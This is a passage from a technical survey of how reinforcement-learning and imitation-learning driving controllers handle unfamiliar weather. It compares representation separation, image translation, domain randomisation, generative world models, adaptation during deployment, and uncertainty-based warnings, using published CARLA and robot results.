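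In a simple racing game, LUSR was also tested on unfamiliar appearances. Averaged over three models with 100 episodes each, it scored 805 in the source version, 801 with a background colour new to the encoder, and 679 in a version that combined all the changes from the four target versions. Maps of the image regions that influenced the policy centred on the road for LUSR, and more on the edges between road and grass for the other methods. This fits the paint-and-grass example, though such maps can mislead, as they did in Pong.

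More training can also make transfer worse. In the racing game, policies using features from DARLA or the plain autoencoder did worse and worse in the target versions as training in the source version continued, while LUSR's transfer stayed steady.

### Redrawing the image

A translator is a network G that turns a target image into a source-like one before the policy receives it. Training G is an attempt to learn g, the function in the earlier dusk example.

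Nobody can film the same drive in sun and rain with every car in the same place, so the images don't come in matching pairs. CycleGAN, a method from 2017, learns from two unpaired collections. G turns rainy images into sunny ones, a second network F does the reverse, and two classifiers try to tell redrawn images from real ones. This resembles adversarial feature learning, with pixels in place of features. An extra loss requires the round trip to restore the original:

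‖F(G(o)) − o‖₁

The round-trip loss discourages G from erasing a car, because F couldn't restore the car without some trace of it. But F might be able to restore the car from a trace too faint for the policy to use. The loss also allows G to swap left and right bends if F swaps them back.

In Xing and colleagues' CARLA test, CycleGAN's three scores were almost identical, so the policy transferred with almost no loss, but it drove badly in every setting. It had to learn from pixels rather than ready-made features, and it had only 50,000 steps, or 83 minutes of driving. In the racing game, with 10 million steps, it scored 709 in the source version, much closer to LUSR's 805 than in CARLA.

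### Delay and flicker

The translator has to run on every frame while the car drives. At 20 m/s, a 50-millisecond delay adds 1 m to the stopping distance. Xing and colleagues considered the extra computation impractical for real-time driving. A small translator that processes each image once might fit into a control loop of ten steps a second, but large video generators are much slower.

A network that redraws each frame separately may also produce a dry road in one frame and a puddle in the next. VR-Goggles, a method that Jingwei Zhang, Lei Tai and colleagues published in 2018, addresses this for robots whose policies trained in a simulator. It redraws the robot's real camera images in the simulator's style, so the policy needs no further training. To reduce flicker, it adds a shift loss:

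‖shift(G(o)) − G(shift(o))‖²

If the translator's input moves by a few pixels, its output should move by the same amount. Most of a scene moves only slightly between consecutive frames, so this encourages consistent video even though the translator trains on single images.

An image translator can be consistent between frames and still be wrong. In the lane-keeping model, a constant error did more harm than one that changed at every frame, so a smooth translator that always draws the lane marking in the same wrong place can be worse than one that flickers.

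### Invented and erased objects

In *RealWeather*, Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted a large video generator to change driving videos from clear weather to fog, rain or snow and back. They made artificial clear versions of real bad-weather videos to get approximate pairs, then used the model's own output to replace the artificial versions with more realistic ones. Their 7,000 bad-weather clips last two seconds each and total just under four hours of video.

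Ning and colleagues warn that this training alone can lead the video generator to invent objects or alter the road. They therefore also trained the generator with reinforcement learning. The reward was how much the lane markings, pedestrians and vehicles in the generated video overlapped those in the original, as outlined by a separate image program. Overlap is the area that both outlines cover divided by the area that at least one covers. The average overlap rose from 0.54 to 0.69. For two outlines of equal size, that means the shared area grew from about 70% to 82% of each.

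An average overlap of 0.69 can't show whether a pedestrian disappeared from a particular video. Some of the mismatch may also come from the program that drew the outlines. Bad weather makes it hard to find the same objects in both versions of a video, so Ning and colleagues had to compute the reward on videos whose weather the generator left mostly unchanged. Object fidelity is therefore hardest to measure in translations to bad weather, which matter most.

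Removing weather also seems harder than adding it. Ning and colleagues had another AI model rate realism, and all five methods rated on both tasks scored lower for removing weather. Their own method scored 4.99 for adding weather and 4.51 for removing it. *AutoAWG* (2026), a generator that adds fog, rain, snow and night to ordinary driving videos, scored 4.82 and 1.51. Ratings for the two tasks may not be strictly comparable, but the pattern makes sense because only a generator that removes fog has to guess what was behind it.

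This favours translating sunny images into rainy ones during development over translating rainy images into sunny ones in the car. An engineer can inspect the results and discard bad ones, and the car needs no extra network. *RealWeather*'s slow generation, which Ning and colleagues list as a limitation, also matters less during development. A modest amount of bad-weather data can be enough. *AutoAWG* was trained on a few thousand images and several hundred videos, and could add fog and snow to recordings from a collection that contained neither.

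### Describing the weather with prompts

In *Prompt-based Visual Alignment for Zero-shot Policy Transfer*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a translator that needs very few driving images. It relies on CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned pictures, which assigns similar lists of numbers to a picture and a matching text.

The method, PVA, starts by learning a description, or prompt, for each image. Every prompt begins with "Driving the car on" and ends with "the day," with 25 learned tokens in between. These tokens are lists of numbers that take the place of words. Ten are the same for every image, five depend on the weather, and a small network computes the other ten from the individual image. Training adjusts the tokens so that CLIP matches each image to its own prompt rather than to prompts for the other weather or for other images.

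To redraw a rainy image as clear noon, PVA replaces the five rain tokens with the clear-noon tokens and keeps the rest. Writing P for this new prompt, it trains the translator G to lower

1 − cos(text(P), image(G(o)))

where text and image are CLIP's outputs and the cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction. A similar loss compares small patches of the image with the prompt. A third loss keeps the redrawn image close to the original in the features of another pretrained network, so that details survive.

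Gao and colleagues trained the translator on 100 images from clear noon and hard rain, then trained a policy by reinforcement learning at clear noon. They gave the competing methods 10,000 images from each of the two weathers. The scores in CARLA were:

| Method | Clear noon (policy training) | Hard rain at noon (images only) | Clear sunset (unseen) | Wet, cloudy sunset (unseen) | Soft rain at sunset (unseen) |
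|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVA | 2,005 | 1,826 | 2,178 | 1,776 | 1,789 |
| LUSR | 1,997 | 776 | 2,079 | 583 | 534 |
| DARLA | 1,207 | 1,257 | 450 | 163 | 1,060 |
| CURL | 1,508 | 1,308 | 801 | 999 | 1,046 |
| CycleGAN | 1,982 | 1,529 | 277 | 637 | 657 |

PVA ranked first in every column. CycleGAN did fairly well in the rain it had trained on but poorly at sunset, as expected, since it had learned to translate between only one pair of weather conditions.

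Gao and colleagues found that CURL kept more of its score than LUSR, the reverse of what Xing and colleagues had found. In hard rain LUSR lost 61% of its score, although its encoder had trained on images of that rain, while CURL lost 13%. In the earlier test LUSR lost nothing and CURL lost 93%. The two groups used different routes, cameras and rewards. Gao and colleagues also trained CURL with greyscale copies of its images, which may have taught it to ignore colour. An engineer can't assume that either ranking will hold on another road.

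"Describing weather in words" is only loosely accurate for PVA, which uses learned tokens. When Gao and colleagues replaced these with an ordinary fixed sentence, the score in hard rain fell to 119, so an engineer couldn't count on preparing a car for snow by typing a description of it. The score fell to 111 without the tokens for the individual image, but only to 1,425 without the weather tokens. The details of the scene therefore matter even more to the policy's performance than removing the weather does.

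The three sunsets were new to the translator and the policy, but CLIP had presumably learned from many pictures of sunsets and wet roads. None of the tests included night, fog or snow. Among its secondary results, the paper reports the same two scores, 1,420.8 and 313.9, for another translator, AdaIN, and for PVA without its patch loss, so one of those entries is probably a copying error.

### Domain randomisation

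Domain randomisation draws new conditions c for each training episode from a distribution P chosen by the engineer, and looks for the policy with the best average return:

max over π of E_{c~P}[J(π, c)]

Here J(π, c) is the expected return of policy π in conditions c. Training the policy requires a reward in every condition, which is easy to provide in a simulator but difficult on a real road. The car needs no extra network after training.

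Earlier results showed that, above all, each fragile cue has to fail in at least one training condition. This becomes harder to ensure as the number of weather properties grows. Suppose rain, fog, light and snow cover each have five levels, drawn independently. All four would be at their worst level in one episode out of 625 on average. Xing and colleagues' 50,000 training steps would allow about 100 episodes of 500 steps, leaving an 85% chance that the policy never trained in the worst combination. Training for longer or deliberately choosing hard conditions would solve that, but only for properties that the engineer thought to include.

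Randomisation can also teach a policy to use the weather instead of ignoring it. If snowy roads in the simulator look white and have low grip, the policy can learn to brake earlier on them. If the simulator draws grip independently of appearance, the policy cannot infer grip from a white road and has to brake early everywhere or risk a crash. CARLA's standard weather settings change only the appearance, so a policy trained with them would learn to treat snow as harmless.

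Some evidence suggests that simulated weather causes the same kinds of difficulty as real weather. *SHIFT* (Sun, Segu and colleagues, 2022) used CARLA to produce a large collection of driving images and tested perception models trained only on clear daytime scenes. A model that labels every pixel scored 83.6% in clear daylight, 54.6% in rain and 42.8% at night, while a model that finds objects scored 46.9%, 41.3% and 15.4%. Performance fell in a similar pattern across weathers in a collection of real driving images. Night was the worst condition for both models, but rain harmed pixel labelling much more than object detection, so the weathers most worth adding to training depend on what the controller needs from the image.

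### Generated weather from driving developers

In 2025 and 2026, several developers announced world models, networks that generate what a car's sensors would record. Many can change the weather on request, which reduces the need to program each effect by hand.

Wayve's *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that generates video for several camera views at once under chosen environmental conditions. Waymo built its 2026 model on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. Waymo's engineers can use a text prompt to change the time of day from dawn to night, or the weather to cloud, fog, rain, snow or sun. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded. Because Genie 3 was trained on a very wide range of videos, the Waymo model can show scenes the fleet has never recorded.

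In October 2026 the Chinese company Hello announced a model for its robotaxis. According to IT之家's *哈啰Robotaxi发布生成式驾驶世界模型HelloWorld* (2026), engineers can describe rain, snow, fog or different light in words, or directly edit the paths of vehicles and pedestrians. The model trains on general video as well as driving data because, according to the technical paper *HelloWorld* (2026), general video shows more kinds of appearance and movement but lacks the road geometry that a simulator needs.

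For reinforcement learning, the generated world has to respond to the car's actions. A recorded drive that a generator has altered to show rain can help train an encoder or an imitation policy, but it shows the same path whatever the policy does. Waymo's model accepts driving actions as input, and *HelloWorld* is also designed for interactive simulation. An interactive model generates each new frame partly from its own earlier frames, so its mistakes can build up. *HelloWorld*'s training is partly meant to make it less sensitive to these mistakes.

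Developers use these systems for both training and testing. Baidu launched Apollo World in November 2026 and is already training its robotaxis with it, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. Baidu says it can generate up to 100,000 km of driving a day, about as much as one test car with a safety driver covers in three years. The article doesn't mention weather, and simulated driving in only sunny conditions would do little to prepare a controller for snow. Wayve's GAIA-3 is aimed more at testing, and can change a scene's appearance to check how robust a driving system is. Autonomous Vehicle International reports early studies in which GAIA-3's simulated tests closely matched real driving results.

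Waymo's announcement does not mention tyre grip. A text prompt that makes a street look snowy may leave the simulated car handling as if the road were dry, unless another part of the simulator changes the dynamics.

### Does generated rain improve driving?

*Drive&Gen* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a project with Waymo, measured how generated video affected a driving model. The model had learned from recordings of real driving, so the results concern imitation learning. It predicted the car's path for the next five seconds, and its error was the average distance between that path and the one the car actually took. The test was open-loop, meaning the predictions did not affect the next images.

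Wang and colleagues compared fine-tuning on real videos alone with fine-tuning on a million generated videos and then real ones, using the same number of training steps. Fine-tuning on the generated videos first reduced the error on real drives by 1.8% overall, 1.2% in rain and 3.1% at night. The improvement in rain may come from having more video of all kinds, because the generated videos were made under the same conditions as the real ones and the improvement was smaller in rain than overall.

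Their generator could also change the weather in a scene without changing the traffic. The model's error was 1.8% higher in generated rain than in generated dry weather, but 14% higher in generated videos than in real videos of the same scenes under the same conditions. An engineer who compared real dry drives with generated rainy ones would therefore blame rain for an increase in error that came mostly from using generated video.

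On real recordings, the error was 13% higher in rain than on average. Real rainy drives differ in traffic and location as well as weather, so the higher error doesn't prove that the generated rain was too mild. But the generated images were 128 by 128 pixels, which is too coarse to show many raindrops.

Wang and colleagues assume that the best path depends mostly on the layout of the road and traffic and hardly at all on the weather, so they score predictions for generated rain against the path from the original drive. If the original car was travelling at 20 m/s and the model predicted a sensible 18 m/s for a wet road, its predicted positions would be off by an average of 5 m over five seconds. The reported average errors are below 1, so this caution would be scored as a serious mistake. Reinforcement learning in an interactive simulator avoids this problem if the simulator makes wet roads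 slippery, because the reward can then favour slowing down.

### Data, delay and unfamiliar weather

The comparison below includes scores from Gao and colleagues' three sunset conditions not seen in training. PVA, LUSR and CycleGAN all scored about 2,000 in the weather used to train their policies.

| Approach | Needed before deployment | Extra work for each image in the car | Scores in unseen weather |
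|---|---|---|---|
| Separation (LUSR) | Images from each weather, sorted by weather | None beyond the usual encoder | 534 to 2,079 |
| Translation (CycleGAN) | Unpaired images from both weathers | A second network redraws the image | 277 to 657 |
| Translation with prompts (PVA) | 100 images from two weathers, and CLIP | A second network redraws the image | 1,776 to 2,178 |
| Variation | A simulator that produces suitable weathers, and rewards in all of them | None | Not in this comparison |

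Neither Xing and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues tested a policy trained with rewards in several weathers, so their results don't show whether separation or translation is better than variation. In 2025, Delavari and colleagues still listed generalisation across diverse environments as an open problem for reinforcement learning in CARLA.

A company can combine the approaches. For example, it could generate rainy images from its dry recordings and train a LUSR encoder on them, which would avoid the need to record in real rain. The encoder's performance would then depend on how closely the generated images matched real rain.

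Loss of grip is the clearest reason to prefer variation, because it keeps snow visible to the policy, while LUSR and translators hide it. However, the simulator's designers have to know how slippery to make the road. Driving on real snow exposes the policy to both its appearance and its actual grip. Waymo has driven tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula, and has tested on closed courses how its cars respond to losing traction on ice.

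## Adapting or withdrawing after deployment

Separation, translation and varied training all take place before a car enters service, so developers have to anticipate the weather it will meet. A deployed controller in conditions they did not anticipate usually has no reward to learn from, because nobody is scoring its driving. It can adapt using only its sensor readings and commands, or it can detect that it should stop driving.

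### Learning from an extra task

In *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment*, Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020) kept training the encoder after deployment, using a task that needs no reward. In their main version, inverse dynamics prediction, a network uses the features of two consecutive images to predict the action taken between them. The controller records its actions, so nobody has to label the data.

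The method, PAD, uses an encoder F, a policy head π that chooses actions, and a task head q that makes the prediction. Training in the source domain lowers

L_RL + αL_task,  L_task = ‖a(t) − q(F(o(t)), F(o(t+1)))‖²

where α sets the weight of the extra task. After deployment only L_task remains, and each step runs as follows:

1. The encoder turns the current image into features, and the policy head chooses an action.
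2. The robot or car moves, and the camera takes the next image.
3. The task head predicts the action from the features of both images.
4. The program compares the prediction with the real action and makes one small change to the encoder and the task head. The policy head stays fixed.
5. The updated encoder processes the image for the next action.

Hansen and colleagues predicted the action from the features rather than the next features from the action, because an encoder that output zero for every image would make the next features perfectly predictable.

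In the lane-keeping model, this task can correct a scaling error but not always a constant one. Suppose the encoder originally output the car's true offset, but in new weather it outputs only a third of it. A command to move 0.06 m then changes the feature by 0.02, so the task head predicts too small a command. Reducing that prediction error triples the feature, which restores the correct reading. If the reading is instead off by a constant 0.3 m and the task head relies on the change between the two features, the constant error cancels out and the task never corrects it.

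Training on the task can also compensate for some changes in dynamics. If a slippery road halves the effect of each steering correction, the features change half as much as expected, so training doubles the offset encoded in the features. The fixed policy head then steers twice as hard, and the car responds as it did before. This would not help once the tyres had reached the limit of their grip.

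### Results with simulated and real robots

Hansen and colleagues trained policies by reinforcement learning on nine simulated control tasks, such as walking and balancing a pole. The average returns, where 1,000 is roughly the maximum, were:

| Policy | Original appearance | New colours | Video backgrounds (eight tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 698 | 467 | 497 |
| Trained with varied colours | 572 | 464 | 470 |
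| Trained with the extra task, no updates after deployment | 755 | 489 | 533 |
| PAD | 746 | 532 | 569 |

The policy trained with the extra task scored 266 points lower with new colours, and updating it recovered 43 of those points, about a sixth. Part of PAD's advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning therefore came from the extra task during training. The updates remained stable in episodes ten times as long and improved the return in six of seven tasks.

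They also trained a robot arm in simulation to push a cube to a target, then tested it on a real arm with 25 runs per condition. The updates raised the success rate from 64% to 88% on a patterned tablecloth, which also increased friction, and from 72% to 84% under moving disco lights. In a simulated test that changed the object, the arm's mounting and its speed together, the updates raised the success rate from 48% to 76%. These results support the idea that inverse dynamics can help with changed physics as well as changed appearance.

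### When the extra task does harm

A badly chosen task can ruin a working policy. Hansen and colleagues tested two extra tasks with an agent that collected objects in a maze, where random actions scored about −870. One task was inverse dynamics. In the other, the network identified whether each image had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees.

| Maze | Rotation, no updates | Rotation, with updates | Inverse dynamics, no updates | Inverse dynamics, with updates |
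|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 729 | 681 | 585 | −416 |
| New walls | −206 | −74 | −302 | −428 |
| New floor | −294 | −209 | −47 | −530 |
| New ceiling | 128 | 281 | 166 | −508 |
| New lighting | −84 | 312 | 239 | −460 |

The scores varied a lot between runs, but updating with inverse dynamics lowered the average in every maze, including the one where the agent had trained. Hansen and colleagues suggest that the extra task must depend on the same features as the main one, and that rotation suits tasks that require scene understanding. Driving requires both scene understanding and motor control, so it isn't obvious which extra task would suit it. Without a reward, a deployed car also couldn't measure whether its updates were helping.

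PAD can also fail when the images change too much. *Generative Modeling Perspective for Control and Reasoning in Robotics* (2024) compares it under strong visual distractions with the latent alignment method described earlier. PAD struggled in every environment. The paper suggests this is because predicting actions does not push the new features back towards the range that the policy head learned to use. The paper is presenting the rival method, but the explanation is plausible. A domain classifier or similar measure compares the old and new features directly, whereas the task head may predict well from features that the policy head cannot use well.

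### Following the light in small steps

Adversarial feature learning did not work well for adapting place recognition from day to night in one step. Wulfmeier, Bewley and Posner (2017), in *Incremental Adversarial Domain Adaptation for Continually Changing Environments*, divided the change into smaller steps. They adapted the encoder from morning to midday, then adapted the result to afternoon, evening and night in turn. At each stage, a domain classifier compared the encoder's features with those from the original morning images.

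Wulfmeier and colleagues' system marks drivable ground in camera images but does not control a car. They used about 2,000 images from each of five times of day in Oxford, and only the morning images had training labels. Without adaptation, mean average precision was 91.6% in the morning and 76.3% at night. The night figure rose to 78.7% with one-step adaptation, 78.8% with one-step adaptation to all the later images together, and 80.2% with incremental adaptation. The incremental method recovered about a quarter of the loss.

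The advantage of adapting in several steps was larger on handwritten digits that became progressively flatter. Adapting in one step raised accuracy on the flattest digits from 84.1% to 87.1%, while adapting in several raised it to 89.9%. The Oxford sequence had one abrupt change, when the street lights came on, and small steps can't help with a change that has no intermediate stages. A car entering a tunnel or driving into a sudden downpour has the same problem.

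Updating is also slow. Each update took about 26 minutes on the graphics processor used, or about 55 updates a day. If dusk lasts half an hour, the light may have changed greatly by the time the encoder is ready. The car would also have to store the morning images, unless it used a generator trained to imitate their features. The generator saved memory but lowered night-time precision to 79.4% and increased the update time to 29 minutes.

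### Forgetting clear weather

An encoder that has adapted to darkness may work less well in daylight, because training for the new domain changes weights it used in the old one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *Adapting to Continuously Shifting Domains* measures it with digits rotated in steps of 45 degrees. Before adaptation, a network recognised 99.2% of upright digits. After adapting through all the steps, it recognised 96.0% of digits at the last angle but 51.6% of upright ones.

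The remedy, called replay, stores a few images from each stage with the network's predictions for them, then penalises the network in later training for changing those predictions. With replay, accuracy on upright digits was 90.4%, and the average over all angles rose from 45.7% to 90.4%. A stronger penalty preserved more of the old ability but made the new angle harder to learn. The method has no labels for the later stages, so if a wrong prediction were stored in fog, later training would penalise the network for correcting it.

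Another approach adapts the network without changing its weights. *An Efficient Domain-Incremental Learning Approach to Drive in All Weather Conditions* (Mirza, Masana and colleagues, 2022) describes a method called DISC for a network that finds objects in driving images. Some of the network's layers rescale their inputs using a stored mean and variance for each feature. DISC stores a separate set of these numbers for each kind of weather and leaves everything else unchanged. When clear weather returns, the car loads the original numbers, which restores the original network exactly.

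The tests added severe simulated fog, then rain, then snow to real driving images. Each figure below is the mean average precision over all the weather conditions seen so far, starting from 91.7% in clear weather.

| Method | Clear and fog | After adding rain | After adding snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 58.9% | 61.9% | 51.8% |
| DISC | 66.2% | 68.8% | 59.7% |
| Further training, one pass through each weather's data | 34.0% | 67.6% | 39.6% |
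| Further training until it stopped improving | 59.4% | 80.0% | 76.2% |
| Joint training on all weathers so far | 95.3% | 97.2% | 97.2% |

After one pass through the foggy data, the average was so low that precision in clear weather must have fallen from 91.7% to at most 68%, even if the network found nothing in fog. Full training did better than DISC after rain and snow, but it needed labelled objects, as did joint training. DISC needs only unlabelled images from each type of weather and a way to tell which type the car is in. Using the numbers for fog in snow lowered performance, so a wrong choice can do harm. Mirza and colleagues suggest using a rain sensor or a weather classifier to choose.

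### Adapting to weather that keeps changing

A controller that can recognise the weather could reuse what it learned about that weather in training. Li, Lei and Zhu (2022) did this in *Self-Adaptive Driving in Nonstationary Environments through Conjectural Online Lookahead Adaptation*, with a reinforcement learning policy that kept to its lane in CARLA while clouds, rain and puddles came and went. A policy trained only in cloudy weather had learned to follow the yellow lines, which were barely visible in rain.

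Their method, COLA, first trains a base policy in cloudy and rainy conditions and stores the drives with their rewards. On the road, it estimates the probability of rain, b, from the latest image and the previous estimate:

b(t) = b(t−1)f / [b(t−1)f + (1 − b(t−1))(1 − f)]

where f is an image classifier's probability that the current image shows rain. Starting from 50%, two frames that each suggest rain with 80% probability raise b to 94%. COLA then takes stored drives from both weathers and calculates which change to the policy's weights would have increased the reward over the next ten steps, or half a second. It gives the rainy drives a weight of b and the cloudy ones 1 − b. A limit on the change keeps the adapted policy close to the base policy. Because the rewards come from storage, the car needs none on the road.

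Li and colleagues compared COLA with four alternatives over 500 episodes of up to a minute each. The first, a base policy, trained in changing weather and then stayed fixed. The second, a meta-learning policy, updated itself from its last few steps. The third averaged action values learned separately in cloud and in rain, and it performed worst. The fourth, an unrealistic reference, calculated its updates from the simulator's actual future. COLA earned more reward than the first three and about as much as the reference.

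The average rewards were 160 in changing weather and 159 in steady cloud, but −146 in steady rain. The changing weather was rainy less than half the time, so a good average there could hide poor driving in rain. The longer lookahead of 20 steps raised the reward in steady rain only to −137 and lowered it in changing weather to 124, because the method assumes the weather stays the same throughout the lookahead.

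COLA also depends heavily on recognising the weather correctly. Updates based on cloudy drives made the car go faster even in rain, and those based on rainy drives slowed it down even under cloud. Using the previous estimate raised classification accuracy only from 90.4% to 91.2%, but the average reward rose from 122 to 152, although individual results varied widely. However, the formula doesn't account for the chance that the weather has just changed. After 100 frames that suggest rain at 80%, it takes 100 equally clear cloudy frames to return to 50%, so the car could respond late to a change. An engineer could reduce the delay by limiting how close b can get to 0 or 1.

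Another problem is that COLA treats any unfamiliar weather as a mixture of cloud and rain. Snow would still produce some value of b, and the policy would update itself as if that value were meaningful.

### Adapting without changing the weights

*Prompt-Driven Domain Adaptation for End-to-End Autonomous Driving via In-Context RL* (Khurram, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) used a large language model as the driver. Once a second, the model received a written description of the road, the surrounding vehicles and the weather. It chose to accelerate, slow down, keep its speed, or change lanes left or right, and a separate planner carried out the decision.

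The program added each past decision and its score to the next prompt, with an instruction to maximise the scores. In-context reinforcement learning relies on the model making better decisions as this record grows, while its weights stay the same. Here the language model scored its own decisions. In one example, it accelerated in light fog and rain on a slightly wet road and scored the decision 0.76 out of 1. An independent program measured safety, comfort and efficiency for the evaluation.

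They tested a motorway junction and a left turn in CARLA, with three levels of traffic and four kinds of weather. The baselines used the same general approach with different prompting methods. Chain-of-thought asks for step-by-step reasoning, Best-of-N generates three answers and takes the one with the highest score, and Self-Refine asks the model to criticise and improve its answer. The average scores over both maps and all traffic levels in severe weather were:

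| Method | Safety | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context reinforcement learning | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Self-Refine | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Best-of-N | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Language model without these methods | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

In-context reinforcement learning clearly improved on the plain language model, but its lead over Self-Refine was small, and the tables don't include a measure of variation between runs. It raised the average safety score more in clear weather (from 0.57 to 0.93) than in severe weather (from 0.71 to 0.96). These averages don't support Khurram and colleagues' conclusion that the method's benefits become more evident in worse weather, which they based on how often it ranked first or second.

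The driver also received the weather and the positions of nearby vehicles as text, so these tests provide little evidence about whether it could cope with camera images degraded by rain. They are better evidence that a record of past decisions can improve high-level choices, such as when to change lanes.

### Disagreement as a warning

If adaptation is too slow or unreliable, the car needs to recognise that it is outside the conditions it can handle. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained several models to imitate the same expert driver. Each model estimates how likely the expert would be to follow a planned path y after observation o. The warning signal is the variance of their answers:

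u(y) = Var over k of log q_k(y|o)

The models should agree in familiar conditions because they have learned from similar examples. For example, log-likelihoods of −1.9, −2.0 and −2.1 have a variance of about 0.007. In an unfamiliar scene, the training data no longer determine the answer, so the models might produce −2, −4 and −9, with a variance of about 9.

The system can use the same models to choose a cautious path. It rates each path by the lowest score any model gives it, then picks the path with the highest rating. Filos and colleagues trained models in one CARLA town and tested them on road layouts that the town lacked, without changing the weather. Success on roundabouts rose from 20% with a single model to 42% with this method, and on unusual turns from 74% to 87%.

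They also recorded the warning signal four seconds before each of 50 crashes. Disagreement was a useful warning, but the likelihood from a single model was not. At 20 m/s, a car travels 80 m in four seconds. It needs 29 m to stop on a dry road with good grip and 102 m on snow, so a four-second warning that is early enough in summer could be too late in winter.

An adaptive version of the method requested help when disagreement passed a threshold, and learned from the answer. CARLA's autopilot stood in for a human driver, and success on the hardest layouts improved as it supplied more examples. A driverless taxi has nobody in the driver's seat to provide this help within a few seconds. Filos and colleagues note that their method is prone to forgetting.

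### Confident and wrong

A policy's confidence in an action is a poor indicator of domain shift. Suppose a network scores steering left 2 points higher than steering right. Softmax, the usual way to convert scores to probabilities, gives steering left a probability of 88%. If glare then triples every score without changing the scene, the difference becomes 6 points and the probability rises to 99.8%. The network has become more confident because its features have left their normal range, even though it has learned nothing about features outside that range.

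Several models can also be wrong together. In the paint-and-grass example, training from similar starting points gave the grass 90% of the influence. Three controllers trained that way would all lose the same cue when snow covered the verge. At 1 m off centre, each would correct the car's position by only 0.02 m per step, and they would not disagree at all. If paint instead had 10%, 50% and 100% of the influence in the three controllers, the corrections would be 0.02, 0.10 and 0.20 m, and the disagreement would be obvious. An engineer can make disagreement more likely by training the models on different data or with different sensors.

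Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, predict whether a car will stay safe. A learned model uses a short series of camera images to forecast what comes next, and a second network estimates the probability of safety. A further step calibrates this estimate, so that when it is 90%, the car should stay safe about 90% of the time. The method treats the controller as a black box and could in principle work with policies trained by imitation or reinforcement learning.

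Calibration in one domain doesn't guarantee calibration in another, so Mao and colleagues adapt the second network to new, unlabeled images by adjusting it to give more decisive answers. The adapted networks kept high accuracy under changed conditions in tests with a simulated racing car, a simulated pole-balancing task and small physical cars. However, the adjustment can make wrong answers more decisive as well as right ones.

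### False alarms and missed alarms

A warning system raises an alarm when a number such as disagreement crosses a threshold, and the choice of threshold trades missed alarms against false ones. Filos and colleagues set their threshold to match a chosen rate of missed alarms on a validation dataset. The number of false alarms then depends on how common dangerous conditions are.

Suppose conditions are dangerous in 1 minute out of 1,000, and a detector flags 95% of the dangerous minutes and 1% of the safe ones. In 100,000 minutes of driving, it would raise 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so more than nine alarms in ten would be false. If each alarm stopped the car, the car would stop needlessly about once every 100 minutes. Raising the detector's threshold would reduce the needless stops, but the detector would then miss more of the dangerous minutes.

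Requiring the alarm to last for several frames removes most false alarms caused by per-step noise, but not those with a lasting cause, such as a harmless smear in the corner of the image. An unfamiliar scene isn't always dangerous. A new mural beside the road may cause more disagreement than a thin layer of ice, which looks almost like a wet road.

How serious an error is also depends on what the car does next. Slowing from 20 m/s to 14 m/s after a weak warning causes little disruption and halves the stopping distance. A car can therefore have a low threshold for slowing down and a higher one for ending the journey.

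### The operational design domain

An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions a company designed it to operate in. It might include mapped city streets, speeds up to 40 mph and light rain, but exclude snow and flooded roads. The company only has to show that the vehicle is safe within these limits, but it has to keep the vehicle inside them.

A written limit doesn't stop the car from crossing it. A weather forecast can keep a car in its depot or bring it back before a storm arrives, but it covers a large area and may miss a single flooded underpass or icy bridge. Forecasts weren't enough for Waymo in Atlanta, where flooding came before the official alert. A detector in the car can find local hazards, but it usually responds after conditions have begun to change, when the car may already be on a bridge or in fast traffic.

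The limits also have to refer to something the car can measure. "No heavy rain" is of little use unless it is defined as, for example, a certain rainfall rate or a minimum range at which the sensors can detect a stopped car. A limit on detection range is more useful, because the same rain may affect a new sensor and a dirty one very differently.

A car that has to withdraw needs to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a stable state with low remaining risk, such as being stopped on a wide hard shoulder. Stopping in a live lane may not qualify, since a driver behind may not see the car in fog. But reaching the shoulder requires steering, and the car may normally steer using the camera that is failing.

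A car that can no longer detect the lane at 20 m/s, and brakes gently at 2 m/s² because the road is slippery, needs 10 seconds and 100 m to stop. If its heading is wrong by just one degree, it drifts 1.7 m sideways over that distance and crosses the lane line after about 49 m. To stop safely, the car therefore needs a source of information that the weather hasn't disabled, such as radar or a map with accurate positioning, and the company has to test the manoeuvre in the conditions that make it necessary.

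### Objections to updating a controller in service

Each update creates a controller that nobody has tested. If PAD ran in a car at ten steps a second, half an hour of driving would produce 18,000 versions of the encoder. Kirk and colleagues point out that safety engineers would have to repeat their checks after every update, an objection that is hard to answer at that rate. Updates can also do harm. In the maze experiments, updates with the wrong extra task ruined the agent's performance in the same maze where it had been trained.

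A company can reduce the number of possible controllers by switching between a few stored sets of numbers, as DISC does, and engineers could test every set before release. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) leaves an imitation-trained driving model unchanged and trains an adapter in simulation to correct its planned path. A second network predicts the long-term result of several corrected paths, and the car follows the best one. In closed-loop tests on reconstructions of real streets, the overall score of one model rose from 19.4 to 66.4 out of 100. The tests did not concern weather, but both added networks are fixed before the drive. A company could also add a rule that stops the car when every path has a poor predicted result.

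Errors can also reinforce themselves. A car that drifts to the right collects images from the right of the lane, and an encoder trained on those images may come to treat that position as normal. Similarly, if the language-model driver wrongly gives a high score to accelerating on a wet road, the score stays in its prompt and makes it more likely to accelerate again. PAD's episodes of ten times the usual length are some evidence against rapid encoder drift. But they involved at most 10,000 updates at one per step, or about 17 minutes at ten steps a second, and the robots kept moving in varied ways. On a long straight motorway almost every command is the same, so an encoder could perform the extra task well while losing features it needs for bends.

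Resetting the encoder after each journey limits how long an error can last, though it also discards useful learning. Another safeguard is to run the original controller alongside the adapted one and slow the vehicle when their commands differ greatly. A large difference doesn't show which controller is right, because a successful adaptation to snow should also change the commands.

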